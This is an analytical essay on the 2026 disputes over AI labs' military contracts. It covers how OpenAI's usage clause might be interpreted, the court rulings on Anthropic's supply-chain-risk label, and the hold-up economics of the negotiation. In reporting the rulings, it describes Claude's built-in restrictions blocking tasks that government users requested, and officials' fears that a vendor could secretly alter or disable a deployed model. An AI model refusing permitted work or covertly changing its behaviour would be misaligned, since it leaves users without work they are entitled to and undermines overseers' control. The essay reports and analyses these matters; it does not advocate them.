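The US government has said it meant "appropriate" to be flexible. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context, and that a computer may perform some functions better than a person. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to launch a weapon, without approving each target it then finds.

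The weapons part of OpenAI's clause applies only where policy "requires human control", but the directive generally requires human *judgment*, and American diplomats have long resisted treating the two words as equivalent. A Department lawyer could therefore argue that the directive never triggers the clause. OpenAI could answer that the parties must have had the directive in mind, because the contract's next sentence cites it, and that judges avoid readings that leave a term with no effect. OpenAI's answer seems stronger, but the company would have avoided the argument by copying the directive's wording.

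The directive is clearer about ranking targets. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that find, track and prioritise targets for an operator, as long as the operator controls which ones to engage. An officer who chooses five targets from a ranked list of 200 therefore complies with the directive, and so with the clause. The directive does not specify how long the officer must spend on each target or how much the officer must know about it.

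Laperruque (2026) warns in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* of systems with a "human in loop in name only". His example is Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targets for human review. Its users spent less than a minute on each target and described themselves as a stamp of approval. At a minute each, one officer could approve all 200 targets in three hours and twenty minutes, and every approval would count as a human decision under the recommendation reading.

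### Whether the contract freezes the law

The existing-rules reading makes the clause depend on other documents, so it matters which version applies. Suppose a president amends the clearance order in 2027 so that software may revoke lower-level clearances by itself. If the contract refers to the rules as they stood in February 2026, OpenAI's system still may not do this. If it refers to the rules in force at the time of use, the restriction disappears without anyone changing the contract.

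OpenAI maintains that the rules in force at signing apply. When a member of the public asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of the action, Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that "we intended it to mean" the law at signing.

Howard and Versweyveld argue that the words do not achieve this. They rely partly on Supreme Court decisions about contracts that conflicted with later laws. In 1871 a railway gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Court held that the railway could stop honouring them. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had taken over failing competitors after regulators promised them favourable accounting treatment, and Congress then abolished that treatment. The banks' contracts required them to comply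 with "all applicable statutes", and the Court took this to include later ones.

These cases support the conclusion less firmly than Howard and Versweyveld suggest. They show that a contract cannot stop Congress from changing the law, and that nobody can enforce a promise that a new law has made illegal. OpenAI instead worries that the government will loosen the rules. The Department can keep a promise to do less than the law allows without breaking any law, and it bought Claude on such terms for about two years. The banks in *Winstar* also won, because the government had promised to bear the risk of a change in the law and so owed damages when the law changed. The question for OpenAI is whether the Department made a comparable promise.

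The other part of their argument is much stronger on that question because it concerns the text. Some international investment contracts contain a "freezing clause", which states that only the law in force at signing will govern the deal. Such clauses would have little point if "applicable law" already meant the law at signing. The published extract contains no freezing clause.

The dates in the extract do not help OpenAI much either. The parties cite the "National Security Act of 1947" and the "FISA Act of 1978", but those years are part of the statutes' names. Congress has amended both many times, and nobody supposes that the Department agreed to follow surveillance law as it stood in 1978. Only the date on Directive 3000.09 identifies a particular version. The sentence that cites the directive requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous systems, but does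 not mention human judgment. Howard and Versweyveld read even this sentence as describing current policy without creating an obligation. If a court disagreed with them, the contract would fix the testing requirement in place but leave the Department free to loosen the rules on human approval.

Those rules include "Department policy", which the Department can change without Congress. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, regards this as the main weakness because the Department "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants" (quoted in Howard and Versweyveld).

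OpenAI can also appeal to a general rule of contract law. If one party knows how a second party understands a term, and the second has no reason to know of a different meaning, courts may adopt the second party's understanding. OpenAI published its reading on February 28, and the Department agreed to the surveillance amendment two days later, apparently without correcting that reading. The argument is weak because the amendment did not concern the date of the law and the Department had signed the main text before OpenAI's post. A letter from the Department confirming OpenAI's reading would be much stronger evidence.

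### "Consistent with applicable laws" and "intentionally"

The two sentences that the parties added on March 2 raise similar problems. The first provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The opening phrase may limit the ban to surveillance that the listed laws forbid, in which case the sentence repeats the rule that the Department must act lawfully. Or the phrase may record that the parties consider the ban compatible with those laws, in which case the ban can forbid more than the laws do.

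The second sentence gives OpenAI a good argument for the wider interpretation because it extends the ban to "commercially acquired" personal information, which agencies consider it legal to buy. If the ban covered only what is already illegal, that extension would have no effect, and courts prefer an interpretation that gives every term an effect. A Department lawyer might reply that the sentence records only what "the Department understands", which is weaker than a promise.

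"Intentionally" is the more serious limit. The executive branch usually justifies collecting Americans' data in foreign intelligence work as incidental, meaning that the agency was targeting someone else. Laperruque applies this to US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military obtained the movements of 980,000 Americans and arguably tracked none of them "intentionally". Tillipman thought the March wording was an improvement but expected that word to give the government wide latitude.

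The gap follows from the legal distinction between purpose and knowledge. A buyer who wants data on foreigners and knows it will include 980,000 Americans acquires the Americans' data knowingly but not purposely. If "intentionally" requires purpose, the clause allows the purchase. A ban on "knowing" surveillance would have covered it, and so would a duty to delete Americans' records once they are discovered.

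Laperruque also points out that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting information, and has denied that searching its own databases counts. Under that definition, an analyst who asks the system which Americans visited a particular mosque has not conducted surveillance, because the Department already held the data. The amendment is stronger on this point than its critics allow, because it covers the "use" of purchased information as well as its "procurement", which is hard to reconcile with a definition limited to collection. But it does not define "tracking" or "monitoring", and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, has suggested that both words might require watching someone over time, which a single query does not do.

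### The Department as first reader

Tillipman's broader objection is that a restriction defined by reference to existing laws and policies leaves the government to interpret it. The Department writes its own policies, and its lawyers advise on what the surveillance statutes permit. If the contract forbids only what those policies and statutes forbid, OpenAI's rights depend on what the Department's duties are, which the Department is used to deciding for itself.

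The government's interpretation of a vague term may also be secret. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain records "relevant" to an authorised investigation. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, accepted that nearly all Americans' phone records were relevant, because investigators might later need some of them. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed this in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York, after hearing from both sides, rejected the interpretation. Laperruque notes that the executive has never published its legal reasoning on buying commercial data, and that no independent court has ruled on the practice.

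OpenAI replies that the contract's wording is only one layer of protection. The company runs its own safety stack, supplies the model only through the cloud, and keeps staff with security clearance involved, so it has some ability to interpret the red lines for itself. This is a fair answer to the narrow point about the text, but its strength depends on who controls those safeguards. On the legal point, OpenAI relies on its impression from the talks that the Department "considers mass domestic surveillance illegal". No published text shows what the Department means by "mass domestic surveillance". Laperruque infers the opposite from the Department's dispute with Anthropic, arguing that the Department would have had little reason to reject a ban on something it already thought illegal.

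### The question about a military operation

The only known dispute over how a restriction applied to a particular use concerned Claude and an operation abroad. The fullest account is in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the August 2026 ruling in which Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California struck down one version of the supply-chain label.

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on March 2 to justify the label. He complained, among other things, that Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems" during military operations, and said the terms of service in Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor "clearly permitted" the use. In a later declaration, he explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies the Department with operational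 software.

Judge Lin found little evidence for this. The record did not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's ability to do the task, the legality or morality of the use, or something else. Michael did not identify anything that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Nobody disputed that Dario Amodei had told the Department, before it imposed the label, that Anthropic had no objection.

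So the two sides agreed about what the terms allowed but disagreed about whether a supplier may ask how its product is used. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, and its usage policy was, in Judge Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit" that it had no technical means to enforce. Asking the software company was one of the few ways it could find out how customers were using Claude. Michael treated the question as evidence of hostility, and his memo cited it as a reason to exclude Anthropic.

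His memo also accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He based this on a December 4, 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders expected the Department to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policies. Because the calls would have been about exceptions to a ban, they could only have widened what the Department was free to do, though its alarm is understandable, since relying on phone calls to a company would be a poor way to make decisions during a war.

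The D.C. Circuit reached a different result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas traced the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the opinion drew the Department's reasons largely from an Under Secretary's memorandum. The majority found "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in the Department's systems presented a risk covered by the statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority considered it the Secretary's responsibility to balance a new technology's risks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

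The courts were applying different statutes, and neither was deciding whether anyone had broken a usage restriction. Their approaches still matter to a company deciding whether to question a use. Judge Lin asked what the Anthropic executive had actually done and found that it did not amount to a threat. A court that lets the Secretary weigh the risk has less reason to examine one remark so closely. The appeals ruling may not be final, since Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to do so.

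### Doctrines that could decide a dispute

If a dispute over "high-stakes" did reach a judge or arbitrator, three legal doctrines could affect the result.

Under the rule of *contra proferentem*, a court that finds two reasonable meanings in a clause prefers the one less favourable to the party that drafted it. A company that relies on its own usage policy is the drafter, so ambiguities tend to count against it. The rule has less force in a negotiated clause, because both sides helped write it. OpenAI says that it and the Department "worked together" on the March sentences. If the Department drafted the "high-stakes" sentence and OpenAI accepted it unchanged, OpenAI could invoke the rule. The Intercept's reporting on the "minimal refusal rates" text suggests that the Department proposed some of the language, although OpenAI says it rejected that part.

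OpenAI would face two obstacles in relying on this rule. First, courts use it to choose between distinct meanings, so it could settle whether the clause follows the existing-rules reading, but not how serious a decision must be to count as high-stakes. Second, in federal contracting, a supplier that signs without asking about an obvious ambiguity usually loses the benefit of the rule. Outside lawyers found the gaps in OpenAI's extract within days, so the company would struggle to argue that they were hidden.

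Course of performance means the way the parties have behaved under the contract so far. If one side repeatedly does something, and the other knows of it, could object and does not, courts give that history great weight in deciding what the words mean. OpenAI's promise to keep cleared staff involved could therefore work against it. Suppose those staff watch officers use the system to rank targets in 50 operations and raise no concern. The Department can then argue that both parties understood the clause to allow ranking. Had OpenAI objected at the third operation, the same history would help the company. Anthropic had no view of the Department's prompts, so it could hardly have accepted uses it did not know about. A supplier that can see more therefore has to object more, and the reaction to Anthropic's question shows that objecting can harm the supplier.

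The last doctrine is deference, which means accepting an official's judgment unless it is unreasonable. Courts do not normally defer to the government's reading of a contract it signed. They sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulations, within limits that the Supreme Court tightened in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). They are also very reluctant to second-guess military judgments. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Court held that a federal employment board could not review the substance of a decision to deny a security clearance.

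OpenAI's clause raises both kinds of question. The meaning of "assume" is a contract question, on which the Department is just another party, but the Department can ask for deference on whether its own policy requires a person's approval for a certain decision. Because the parties defined the restriction through the Department's rules, the Department has the advantage in interpreting most of it.

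Courts can reject the government's reading of a statute even in national security cases. The Northern District of California gave the Department "maximum deference" and still held that the supply-chain statute did not cover Anthropic's conduct. Judge Lin read the statute in light of a 2010 Senate report that described concern about malicious code and counterfeit parts, and concluded that Congress was targeting covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling on the parallel statute. The materials a court uses to interpret a text can decide a case, and there is very little material for OpenAI's clause. Nobody has published the negotiating drafts, and the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section in the copy of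 the contract that The Intercept obtained.

### "Automated" decisions in an independent court

European data protection law contains a phrase much like OpenAI's, and judges with no stake in the answer have interpreted it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose heading refers to "automated individual decision-making", gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

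The leading case began when a German lender refused a woman a loan. The lender had relied on a score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit-rating agency, that estimated how likely she was to repay. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and to delete information she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions, which is the recommendation reading applied to credit scoring.

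The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument on December 7, 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly, based on the purpose of the rule. If only the lender's refusal counted, the borrower might get no explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA could decline to explain on the ground that it had not made the decision.

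The same test would give a very different answer to the question about the officer and the 200 targets. A judge would ask how often officers depart from the ranking. The ranking would count as the decision, regardless of who signed the order, if officers took the system's top five in 97 of 100 operations, and as advice if they replaced two or three of the five most of the time. The judge could check this in the logs, so a vague standard of this kind need not be hard to verify.

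The European wording was no stricter than OpenAI's. Read literally, "solely" exempts any case in which a banker takes the last step, so SCHUFA's interpretation had at least as much textual support as the Department's would have. The difference lay in who could complain and who judged the complaint. The borrower could assert her own right before a data protection authority and in courts independent of both SCHUFA and the lender. A person whom the Pentagon's system flags has no evident rights under OpenAI's contract and will probably never learn of the flag. Only OpenAI, which is not the party harmed, can object.

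The comparison has limits because the GDPR is a law, whereas a contract records a bargain between two parties. The GDPR is meant to protect individuals, so judges have reason to interpret it generously in their favour. It also does not apply to governments' national security activities. European judges might have been more cautious about a ranking of military targets than about credit scores.

### Predictions about interpretation

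The Department interprets the clause first, often in secret, so in practice it will probably adopt the narrowest reading the words allow. For "high-stakes decisions", that reading combines the existing-rules and recommendation readings. The Department would let the system rank targets and flag people, but would still require an official to sign clearance decisions. OpenAI will probably keep describing the restriction broadly in public. Disputes are likely to appear as complaints about a supplier's attitude, as in Anthropic's case, and rarely as lawsuits over what a word means.

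It would count against this prediction if the Department gave up a use that no existing rule forbade and cited the clause as the reason, or if the parties wrote a joint definition that included rankings officers almost always follow. The frozen-law claim will be tested if the Department replaces the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 with a looser one. If officials then kept applying the old version to OpenAI's system, OpenAI would have been right about the contract, however a court might have read the wording.

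## Hold-up: using the other side's dependence to change the terms

By February 2026 the Department and Anthropic agreed on what Claude's usage policy prohibited but disagreed about whether the prohibitions should stay. By then each side depended on the other. This can lead to what economists call hold-up, in which one party exploits the other's dependence to get better terms after the deal is made.

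### What counts as hold-up

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the standard account in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their example, a printer installs a press for a publisher and charges $5,500 a day, of which $1,500 covers running costs. The only other interested publisher would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can demand a lower rate, and the printer will accept anything above $3,500 because it has already spent the money on the press. The publisher can therefore take up to $2,000 a day that the printer expected to receive.

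Oliver Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), described how hold-up becomes possible. Many suppliers may compete for a contract before anyone signs it. Afterwards, the winner has spent money it can recover only from this customer, and the customer has arranged its work around this supplier, so neither can easily go elsewhere.

Hard bargaining differs from hold-up mainly in its timing. A publisher who insists on a low rate before the printer buys the press is bargaining hard, and the printer can still refuse and lose nothing. Hold-up also differs from breach, which is a failure to do what the contract requires. The publisher in the example may not break any promise if the lease is month to month.

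Economists dispute the best-known historical case of hold-up. Klein and his co-authors wrote that General Motors agreed in 1919 to buy its closed car bodies from Fisher Body at cost plus 17.6%, and that Fisher exploited the deal when demand soared, partly by refusing to build plants next to GM's. GM bought the rest of Fisher in 1926, supposedly to escape. Ronald Coase re-examined the records in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000) and concluded that no hold-up had occurred. GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, and the Fisher brothers helped to run GM. Klein has defended a revised version of the story. The logic of hold-up holds whoever is right, but the dispute is a reason for caution about how often hold-up happens.

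### The sums, with and without a sanction

Suppose a lab can spend 60 to build a classified version of its model, which would be worth 100 to the state and nothing to anyone else. Building it would create a gain of 40. If the two sides settle the price only after the lab has built it, the 60 is already spent and does not affect the bargaining. With equal bargaining power they split the 100 evenly, so the lab receives 50 and loses 10. A lab that expects this will not build the model, and the gain of 40 is lost.

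A price of 80, agreed beforehand, would leave each side 20 better off, but only if the state cannot reopen the price later. That is hard to ensure when the state may have the right to terminate the contract for convenience.

Now suppose the state threatens a sanction that would cost the lab 200 if the talks fail. Without a deal, the lab would end up at −200 and the state at 0, so a deal worth 100 would leave the pair 300 better off. Splitting that gain equally gives the lab −50 and the state 150, whereas each would get 50 without the threat. Instead of handing over cash, the lab can do unpaid work or give up usage restrictions that it values.

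Under the same rule, each side gets its outside option plus half of whatever a deal adds, so the result changes with the threat.

| What happens if talks fail | Lab's outside option | State's outside option | Lab's share of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side walks away | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The state imposes the sanction | −200 | 0 | −50 |
| The state imposes it, at a cost to itself of 40 | −200 | −40 | −30 |
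| The state imposes it, with a 25% chance that courts let it stand | −50 | 0 | 25 |
| The same, with a 75% chance | −150 | 0 | −25 |
| The state compels supply at a price of 20, after a legal fight costing it 10 | 20 | 70 | 25 |

The lab's share is below 60 in every row, so a lab that expected any of these outcomes would not build. The figures also depend on the lab believing the threat. In the third row, the state would lose 40 by carrying out the threat and gain nothing in that negotiation, so a lab might expect it to back down. The threat is easier to believe if the state buys from several labs and wants the others to see what a lab loses by refusing.

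### The Department's pressure on Anthropic

The fullest public record of the negotiation is in Judge Lin's August 27 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, with the two disputed restrictions in place throughout. Anthropic had built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, and had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. These are relationship-specific investments, but they are small compared with the cost of Claude itself, which Anthropic can sell to anyone.

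In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Department's own AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December 4, Amodei and Under Secretary Michael exchanged draft wording by email. At this stage it was hard bargaining over a new purchase, and the Department was free to buy from another supplier.

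The talks changed on February 24, when Amodei met Pete Hegseth. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Department, the Department's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry to supply national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

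Judge Lin saw a contradiction between the two threats, since the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the label treated it as a danger. They do conflict as descriptions of the company, but they are consistent as bargaining moves because both make refusal less attractive to Anthropic. The label would worsen Anthropic's outside option, while the Act, if it reaches that far, would improve the Department's by giving it Claude without a deal. The last row of the table roughly represents the threat to use the Act.

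Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designations, under two separate statutes, reached the company on March 4.

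Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its prototype agreement with the Department had a ceiling of $200 million, so even a loss of $2 billion would have been ten times the ceiling. In the worked example, the sanction is only twice the value of the deal. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the label, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

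This goes beyond textbook hold-up. The publisher in the printing example can stop buying from the printer, but it cannot forbid other businesses to deal with the printer. The Department combined an ordinary buyer's leverage with a government's power over third parties. Most of Anthropic's potential loss was business with other customers, so it came from the government's power over third parties and had little to do with money sunk in Claude Gov.

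The Department also had the gentler option of winding down the relationship. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, contrasts that option with the course the Department took. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the Department to another supplier. A wind-down would have kept both sides in the first row of the table.

### Anthropic's hold over the Department

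The Department saw itself as the victim of hold-up. Hegseth wrote that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". The Department did depend on Claude, which defence contractors had built into products they sold to the government. Trump gave agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime. The Department's Chief Information Officer then set a limit of 180 days for removing it, which suggests that the Department could not replace it overnight.

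Suppose Claude is worth 100 to the Department, the next-best model is worth 85, and switching costs 45. Before the Department switches, its alternative is worth only 40, so Anthropic could in principle demand up to 60 for staying. Once the Department has paid for the switch, that maximum falls to 15. A supplier's power to demand new terms is therefore greatest at the start of a dispute, and an order to keep supplying for six months removes most of it by giving the buyer time to switch.

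Michael feared something worse than a price rise. In his memo he imagined Anthropic disabling Claude, or changing its behaviour, during a military operation because it felt someone had crossed its red lines. Anthropic says it cannot access a model once the Department has deployed it, and by the summer the government had stopped disputing this in Judge Lin's court.

A stronger form of the worry is about future models. AI models go out of date quickly, so the Department needs new ones from somebody, and Anthropic decides how it trains each new Claude. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold technology, or put conditions on it, can create an operational risk without intending any sabotage. This is a fair description of dependence, but it applies to every AI company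 that supplies the military, including those that accepted the Department's terms.

There is little evidence that Anthropic used the power it had. Hold-up means seeking better terms than the original ones, and Anthropic was asking to keep some of the original terms. It offered to loosen the rest and to help its customer leave. The nearest thing to a threat was the executive's question about a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, and Anthropic put into the court record press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

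The Department has a better argument than hostage-taking, which is that its reliance on Claude had made Anthropic's terms more burdensome even though they had not changed. A ban on certain uses is a small burden while a customer is testing a product, and a much larger one once commanders plan around it. Still, the Department had agreed to the terms before it became reliant, and a buyer who foresees this problem can ask to have the restriction removed before building anything on the product.

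### How two courts judged the sanction

The two designations went to different courts because Congress had assigned review of one to the D.C. Circuit. Neither court used the language of hold-up, but both had to decide whether a supplier's refusal of terms, together with the Department's dependence on that supplier, could justify a designation.

Judge Lin ruled that it could not. The statute before the Northern District of California concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system, and she read it as excluding open disagreement. The restrictions had also been normal for two years, during which the government praised Claude. If the Department no longer trusted Anthropic, it could use its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude, with the company's help. On less drastic measures, she found only boilerplate statements in the record that none were available.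 The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic.

She also concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She reasoned in part that officials wanted "to make a public example" of the company, which would deter other AI companies and defence contractors. She granted a permanent injunction and set aside the Department's action, according to Techdirt's *supply chain risk* page.

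The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. When it refused to suspend the other label on April 8, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Department reconsidered the label in early June and kept it.

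On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the label by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, which requires no bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but said the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

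The majority gave two kinds of evidence for the risk. First, restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. One case, in 2025, involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Judge Lin had treated that incident as a fault that Anthropic promptly helped to fix. Second, the dispute over the operation abroad had, in the majority's view, left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

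Katsas answered Anthropic's point about deployed models by saying that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of investigating every contractor's use of Claude. He rejected the First Amendment claim because, in the majority's view, the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, not for its views on AI policy.

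That last finding matters most for bargaining. Judge Lin had treated the label as punishment for speech, which is illegal however difficult the negotiation. The majority saw it as a lawful response to the refusal itself. Under that reading, the Secretary can make the same threat to the next supplier that refuses a term.

Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to give the Secretary what he wanted or be labelled a threat too. She read the statute as aimed at deceptive and deliberately subversive acts, noting that "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". At the May hearing, she had said that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

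The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute she applied, which covers an "adversary" who may "subvert" rather than "any person" who may "manipulate". The two courts do disagree about why the government acted. The practical effect favors the government, since one surviving label is enough to keep Claude out of the Department's systems.

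For other suppliers, the appeals ruling resembles a move from the fourth row of the table to the fifth. A lab that gave the sanction a 25% chance of surviving in court could expect a share of 25, while one that gives it a 75% chance can expect −25. Those percentages are invented, but the ruling clearly weakens suppliers' position. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint in legal terms, arguing that the decision turned a protection against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive procurement tool. CCIA is a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, so its alarm is unsurprising. But the majority's reading of "manipulate" seems to fit any company that trains refusals into a model and will not remove them on request.

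Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court on October 13. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also contends that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The panel had called any such error harmless because Anthropic later argued its case to the Department and lost. The petition was still pending in late November. Morse predicts a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

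### Why the parties did not reach a deal

Simple bargaining theory does not explain why the two sides failed to agree and the threat was carried out. If both sides know what a deal is worth and what they would lose without one, they should reach an agreement before anyone acts on a threat. Anthropic faced a possible loss of billions, and the Department faced six months of replacing a product that its Secretary admired.

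James Fearon addressed the same puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), where he asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both of them the losses of war. He considered three answers. The parties may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, which each has reason to exaggerate. They may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Or they may be unable to divide the thing in dispute, though Fearon doubted that this happens often, because parties can usually compensate each other in other ways.

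Misjudgment probably played some part. Anthropic may have expected the courts to block a sanction, and one court did so within a month. If it thought the sanction had a 25% chance of surviving, a loss of 200 became an expected loss of only 50, and giving up both restrictions may have seemed worse. Hegseth said he had "many other vendors to choose from", which suggests he thought the Department had a strong outside option. Each side was partly right, and they had only three days to find out more.

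Distrust may also have weakened the threat. In Judge Lin's court the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever rights the contract gave the Department. She took this as a concession that accepting the terms on February 27 would not have saved the company. If so, the threat was badly designed, because yielding would not have removed it. The inference may be too strong, since the government's lawyers made the argument months later and Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that agreeing would avoid the label.

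The Department's wish to avoid a precedent explains more. Its January memo applied to every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have invited requests from the other suppliers. Suppose that keeping Claude is worth 40 to the Department and that it loses 10 for each supplier allowed two restrictions. If only Anthropic gets the exception, the Department is 30 ahead. If five suppliers get the same terms, it loses 50 and ends up 10 behind. The wish to avoid a precedent would also explain why the Department carried out a threat that harmed its own interests, and it fits Judge Lin's finding about a public example, whether or not that motive was lawful.

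Two pieces of evidence count against a pure precedent explanation. The Department signed a contract with OpenAI on February 27 that contained written limits, though weaker ones. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here." A department determined never to grant an exception would probably not have been close to a deal. Judge Lin thought the record was consistent with a plan to punish Anthropic publicly and then settle quietly. Perhaps the Department cared less about the final wording than about showing that refusal had consequences.

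Anthropic also had a reputation to protect. It had told employees, customers and the public for years that it would hold certain lines. Conceding three days after an ultimatum would have damaged that reputation and shown the Department that ultimatums work. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but most of that growth came after a court had suspended the sanctions, so it does not show what holding firm would have cost.

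Principle is harder to separate from reputation, because a company gains from looking principled. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the terms, and the company argued that removing the limits would erode its founding purpose. Such a commitment is hard to buy out, which is one way a dispute can become indivisible. But Anthropic's objection was not absolute. It gave up most of its restrictions, offered exceptions, kept trading drafts after the label, and defended its position on autonomous weapons partly by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough.

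The public quarrel probably made each of these problems worse. Judge Lin described private emails that stayed respectful and productive while officials and executives argued in the press. Once Hegseth had set a deadline and Amodei had publicly rejected it, each would have lost standing by accepting a compromise that had been available in January. Precedent and public commitment together seem the most likely explanation, with principle setting the minimum that Anthropic would accept.

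### What hold-up predicts

The theory predicts that as the military builds a model into more of its work, the side that can replace the other faster will win more of the later disputes over usage restrictions. The Department would then keep several suppliers on its classified networks and press for wider terms when it renews or extends a contract, after a lab has invested and before it can afford to lose the work. Labs would spend less of their own money on versions that only the government can use, or ask for payment in advance. A threat like the one Hegseth made would have its greatest effect out of public view, by deterring suppliers from proposing restrictions at all.

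The clearest evidence so far against the investment part of this prediction is that other labs kept signing classified deals after February. But they may have little at stake, since most of what they spend on a model is useful to every customer. The evidence would be stronger if a lab put large sums into a government-only model without guaranteed payment, or if a supplier refused a new term and the Department merely stopped buying.

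The rehearing petition could provide a clearer test of whether fear of the sanction kept the wording loose. If the full court strikes down the label, refusing the Department becomes less risky for every supplier, and the next contracts should contain firmer restrictions than those signed in 2026. If the wording is still as loose, that fear was probably not the cause.

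## Who decides what the contract leaves open: residual control rights

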